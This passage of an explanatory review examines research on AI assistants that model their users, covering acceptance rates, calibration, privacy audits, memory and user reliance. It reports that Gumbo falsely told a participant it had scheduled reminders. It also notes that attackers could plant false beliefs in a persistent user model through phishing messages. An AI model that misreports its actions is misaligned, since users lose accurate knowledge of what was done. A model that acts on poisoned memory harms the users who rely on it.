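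Zhou and colleagues read 50 of the suggestions to see why some failed. The partner did well when a request named the technical problem, such as converting a particular class to a different format, even if it left out some details. It did badly when a developer asked for advice without giving any context. Its stated confidence was typically 90 to 95 per cent for suggestions that succeeded and often lower, for example 70 per cent, for those that failed. When its confidence was low, it gave generic advice, particularly in troubleshooting. This is unsurprising, since a profile of how a developer likes to work does not contain the cause of a new bug.

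The developers' published comments are favourable. One wrote that the partner "helps me explicitly write out rules I already have in my previous conversations". Another said they worked more efficiently with it, and a third thought its profile of them was accurate.

### What acceptance leaves open

A developer who accepts a suggestion has not yet seen what the coding agent will do with it. Acceptance is therefore a prediction that the suggestion will help. The choices between plans in Planorama were also predictions, and they did not identify the plans that helped. The study did not measure whether the developers' programs had fewer faults or took less time to write, and it had no comparison group working without the partner. Zhou and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that participants found the system "better aligned with their intent and useful 86% of the time".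 That figure is the acceptance rate, and the study did not measure alignment against an alternative.

The acceptance rate also does not show how much the user model contributed. The partner's suggestions included adding tests for a new function and keeping edits small, which many developers would accept from someone who knew nothing about them. Researchers could test this by basing some suggestions on another developer's profile. If acceptance hardly fell, the profiles would add little. To find out whether the software improved, they could switch the partner on in a random half of sessions and compare completion times and later corrections.

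The study shows that people with real projects and habits usually found the partner's advice acceptable. The tests with simulated users could not show this, because the designers had chosen those users' habits.

### Inferring needs from a computer screen

The partner agent learns only from coding sessions. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can learn from anything a person does on a computer. It takes screenshots as the person types or clicks, and a model that can process images describes them in words.

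A language model then turns these descriptions into propositions about the user, such as "is likely going to a friend's wedding". It gives each one a confidence from 1 to 10 and a rate of decay, so that the system stops using a passing activity sooner than a lasting fact. The system also searches for earlier propositions on the same subject and has the language model revise them.

No formula connects the confidence figures to the evidence, though they look like the probabilities in inverse planning. In an example from the paper, one proposition is that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and another is that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Both have a confidence of 6. The language model merges them into "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10. If each observation were independent evidence that raised an even chance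 to 0.6, Bayes' rule would give 0.69 for the two together.

Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo on top of this user model. Gumbo makes suggestions without being asked, so it needs a rule for when to interrupt. It shows a suggestion if

p × B − (1 − p) × C > −p × M

Here p is the probability that the user would value the suggestion, B is the benefit of a suggestion they value, C is the harm of a needless interruption and M is the harm of missing a useful one. The rule amounts to interrupting when p is greater than C / (B + C + M). Suppose an assistant considers warning the Lisbon organiser that a cheap flight lands after the last train. With B at 5, C at 6 and M at 2, it should give the warning if p is above 0.46. In Gumbo, a language model estimates all four numbers, so the rule's reliability depends on those estimates.

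### How accurate the inferences were

In the first test, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its propositions. They rated 76 per cent correct, including all those with the maximum confidence. Two simpler versions of the system did about as well, at 73 and 74 per cent, but participants preferred the full version's propositions more often in direct comparisons.

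Some of the correct propositions, such as that the person "values their privacy", would fit almost anyone. One participant said that people should use the system instead of asking about zodiac signs. Horoscopes feel accurate even to people they were not written for, and some of the system's propositions may have felt accurate for the same reason. Showing participants some propositions from a stranger's inbox would have revealed how many of their own were specific to them.

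Shaikh and colleagues also report that the confidence figures were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the propositions were correct. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that could not search for earlier propositions. But a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18 without distinguishing correct propositions from incorrect ones.

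Gumbo was less well calibrated when five people used it on their own computers. They judged 79 per cent of its propositions correct, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from underconfidence. Shaikh and colleagues reasonably prefer this to overconfidence, but an underconfident assistant may withhold useful suggestions.

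### Five days with Gumbo

Gumbo observed the five participants silently for a day and then made suggestions for four days. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. One participant was moving across the country with a roommate. Gumbo inferred their budget and destination, made a schedule by working backwards from the move-in date, and found moving companies. Another participant liked planning trips himself. The user model included this preference, so Gumbo offered ideas for his honeymoon and left the itinerary to him.

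About 21 per cent of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a college sports game, although it had no access to the computer's notifications. An assistant with a detailed model of its user can thus still give the user false beliefs about the assistant. Gumbo also suggested things that participants had already done or were about to finish.

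All five participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance. One said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Two wanted to keep using Gumbo after the study. The study included no version of Gumbo without a user model, so the ratings do not show how much observing participants' screens contributed.

A user model also needs time to become useful. *Deep Personalization* (2026) tested Coco, another desktop assistant that makes suggestions unprompted, with ten people for a week. On the first day, six of them received no helpful suggestions. One of the researchers also used Coco for a week. By the fifth day, it had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a to-do item and to stay silent when the researcher was reading through the whole document.

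### Mistakes that outlast the task

A user model that persists between conversations can carry mistakes from one task into others. In the email test, the system mistook a phishing message for evidence of one participant's own interests and gave the resulting proposition fairly high confidence. Any application that consulted the user model could then have acted on that proposition. Shaikh and colleagues point out that an attacker could write messages to plant false propositions.

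A system can also draw wrong conclusions from correct observations. If the Lisbon organiser searches for ground-floor flats because one friend cannot manage stairs, the system may record that the organiser cannot manage them. When planning a later trip without that friend, it might leave out a walk up to a castle, and the organiser would see a slightly duller itinerary with no sign of the error. None of these studies tracked how long wrong entries lasted or how many later suggestions they affected. The longest study lasted three weeks, which left little time for a once-correct profile to go out of date.

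### Private facts, including other people's

In Shaikh and colleagues' system, a language model audits each new observation before the system learns from it. The audit covers what information the observation contains, whom it concerns and whether the user would expect to share it. It is meant to let through a work email about a conference, for example, and block a bank password.

Participants in the email test nevertheless flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violating their privacy. One was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. During the Gumbo deployment, the audit also allowed sensitive inferences about a participant because that person had discussed the topics with others. Telling a friend something does not imply consent to a permanent record of it, and the participant wanted stricter standards than their own behaviour implied.

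The friends named in those emails had not agreed to take part. A user model for group planning would constantly raise the same problem, because the organiser's record has to include one friend's difficulty with stairs and another's spending limit.

Commercial assistants also store facts without being told to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data and found that users had initiated only 84 (4.1 per cent). *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64 per cent, among 7,051 memory updates, and contrasted this with the statement on OpenAI's help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Automatic storage saves effort, and few people would dictate their own profile, but users then cannot know what the record contains unless they look.

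### Handing over the decision

An assistant that knows a user well may also tempt them to let it decide. The best evidence on this concerns language models in general. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies how people ask for help with personal questions. It distinguishes requests for the model to make a judgement, such as "Make a plan for what I should do this evening", from requests for material that helps users judge for themselves, such as a list of options for the evening.

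Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify about 68,000 public prompts, from WildChat and *ThoughtTrace*, and 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their own chat histories. In the donated messages, the share of requests in which people handed a judgement over to the model rose steadily between December 2022 and August 2026. Requests for a decision became more common, while requests for options became less common. The trend in the public prompts was weaker. Across all the WildChat prompts, including those that were not personal questions, only requests to interpret a situation or a person clearly increased.

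People were often unaware of their habits. Asking for a decision was the most common of the eight kinds of request in the donated data, but by participants' own estimates it was fourth. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. The analysis may have influenced these answers, since it divided their requests into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself".

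These figures describe reliance in general. They don't show whether user models affect it, because *LLMs as Oracles* does not compare assistants with and without a stored profile. A profile could increase reliance by making advice more specific and convincing, or reduce it by recording which decisions users want to make themselves, as Gumbo's did for the honeymoon.

The wording of a request also does not show what the person did with the answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide about a donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. Human advice had no effect either, so this decision may have been hard to influence.

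What people ask an assistant to do depends partly on how the assistant behaves. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week study of 1,015 people and found that those whose chatbot consistently agreed or disagreed with them asked it to make judgements for them slightly more often than those with a balanced one (5.4 and 5.5 per cent of messages, against 4.4). They also trained models to leave more of the judgement to the user. Participants in a 200-person test preferred the original answers, but thought the new ones would better help them develop their own interpretation. Alignment based only on which answers people preferred would train assistants to decide for them.

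### Safeguards and whether they work

Gumbo has a page where users can read, edit, add and delete propositions. Participants read them, with mixed reactions. One felt judged, another felt understood, and a third would have hidden the propositions about their abilities even if they were true. Hiding them would spare the user's feelings but also make mistakes harder to find. Nobody tested how many wrong propositions people notice on such a page, or whether correcting them improves later suggestions. People in the PlanTogether study caught nearly all the faulty suggestions, but they were checking a plan they were working on, not a long list of statements about themselves.

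Preferences are harder to delete when a system keeps the evidence it inferred them from. If a developer deleted a preference only from the partner agent's profile, the agent could infer it again from the stored sessions.

CogInstrument waits for the user's confirmation, but the partner agent updates its profile without asking about each entry. It asks for approval only when it makes a suggestion, so a developer can reject a bad suggestion while the belief behind it stays in the profile. One Gumbo participant wanted the system to ask before relying on inferences it was unsure of. Shaikh and colleagues propose a similar check for information that seems out of character, which might have stopped the phishing message. None of these studies compared a system that asks before storing with one that does not.

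Keeping data on the user's own device limits who can see it. Coco does this for its observations and memory. Gumbo stored its propositions on participants' computers, but the models that processed their screens ran on the researchers' servers. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the partner agent on the developer's device, but their study used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Local storage doesn't prevent wrong inferences or keep details about the user's friends out of the record.

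Only the automatic audit has a measured failure rate among these safeguards, with people flagging 7 of 180 propositions. This figure does not show how much the audit helped, because Shaikh and colleagues did not count how many propositions people would have flagged without it.
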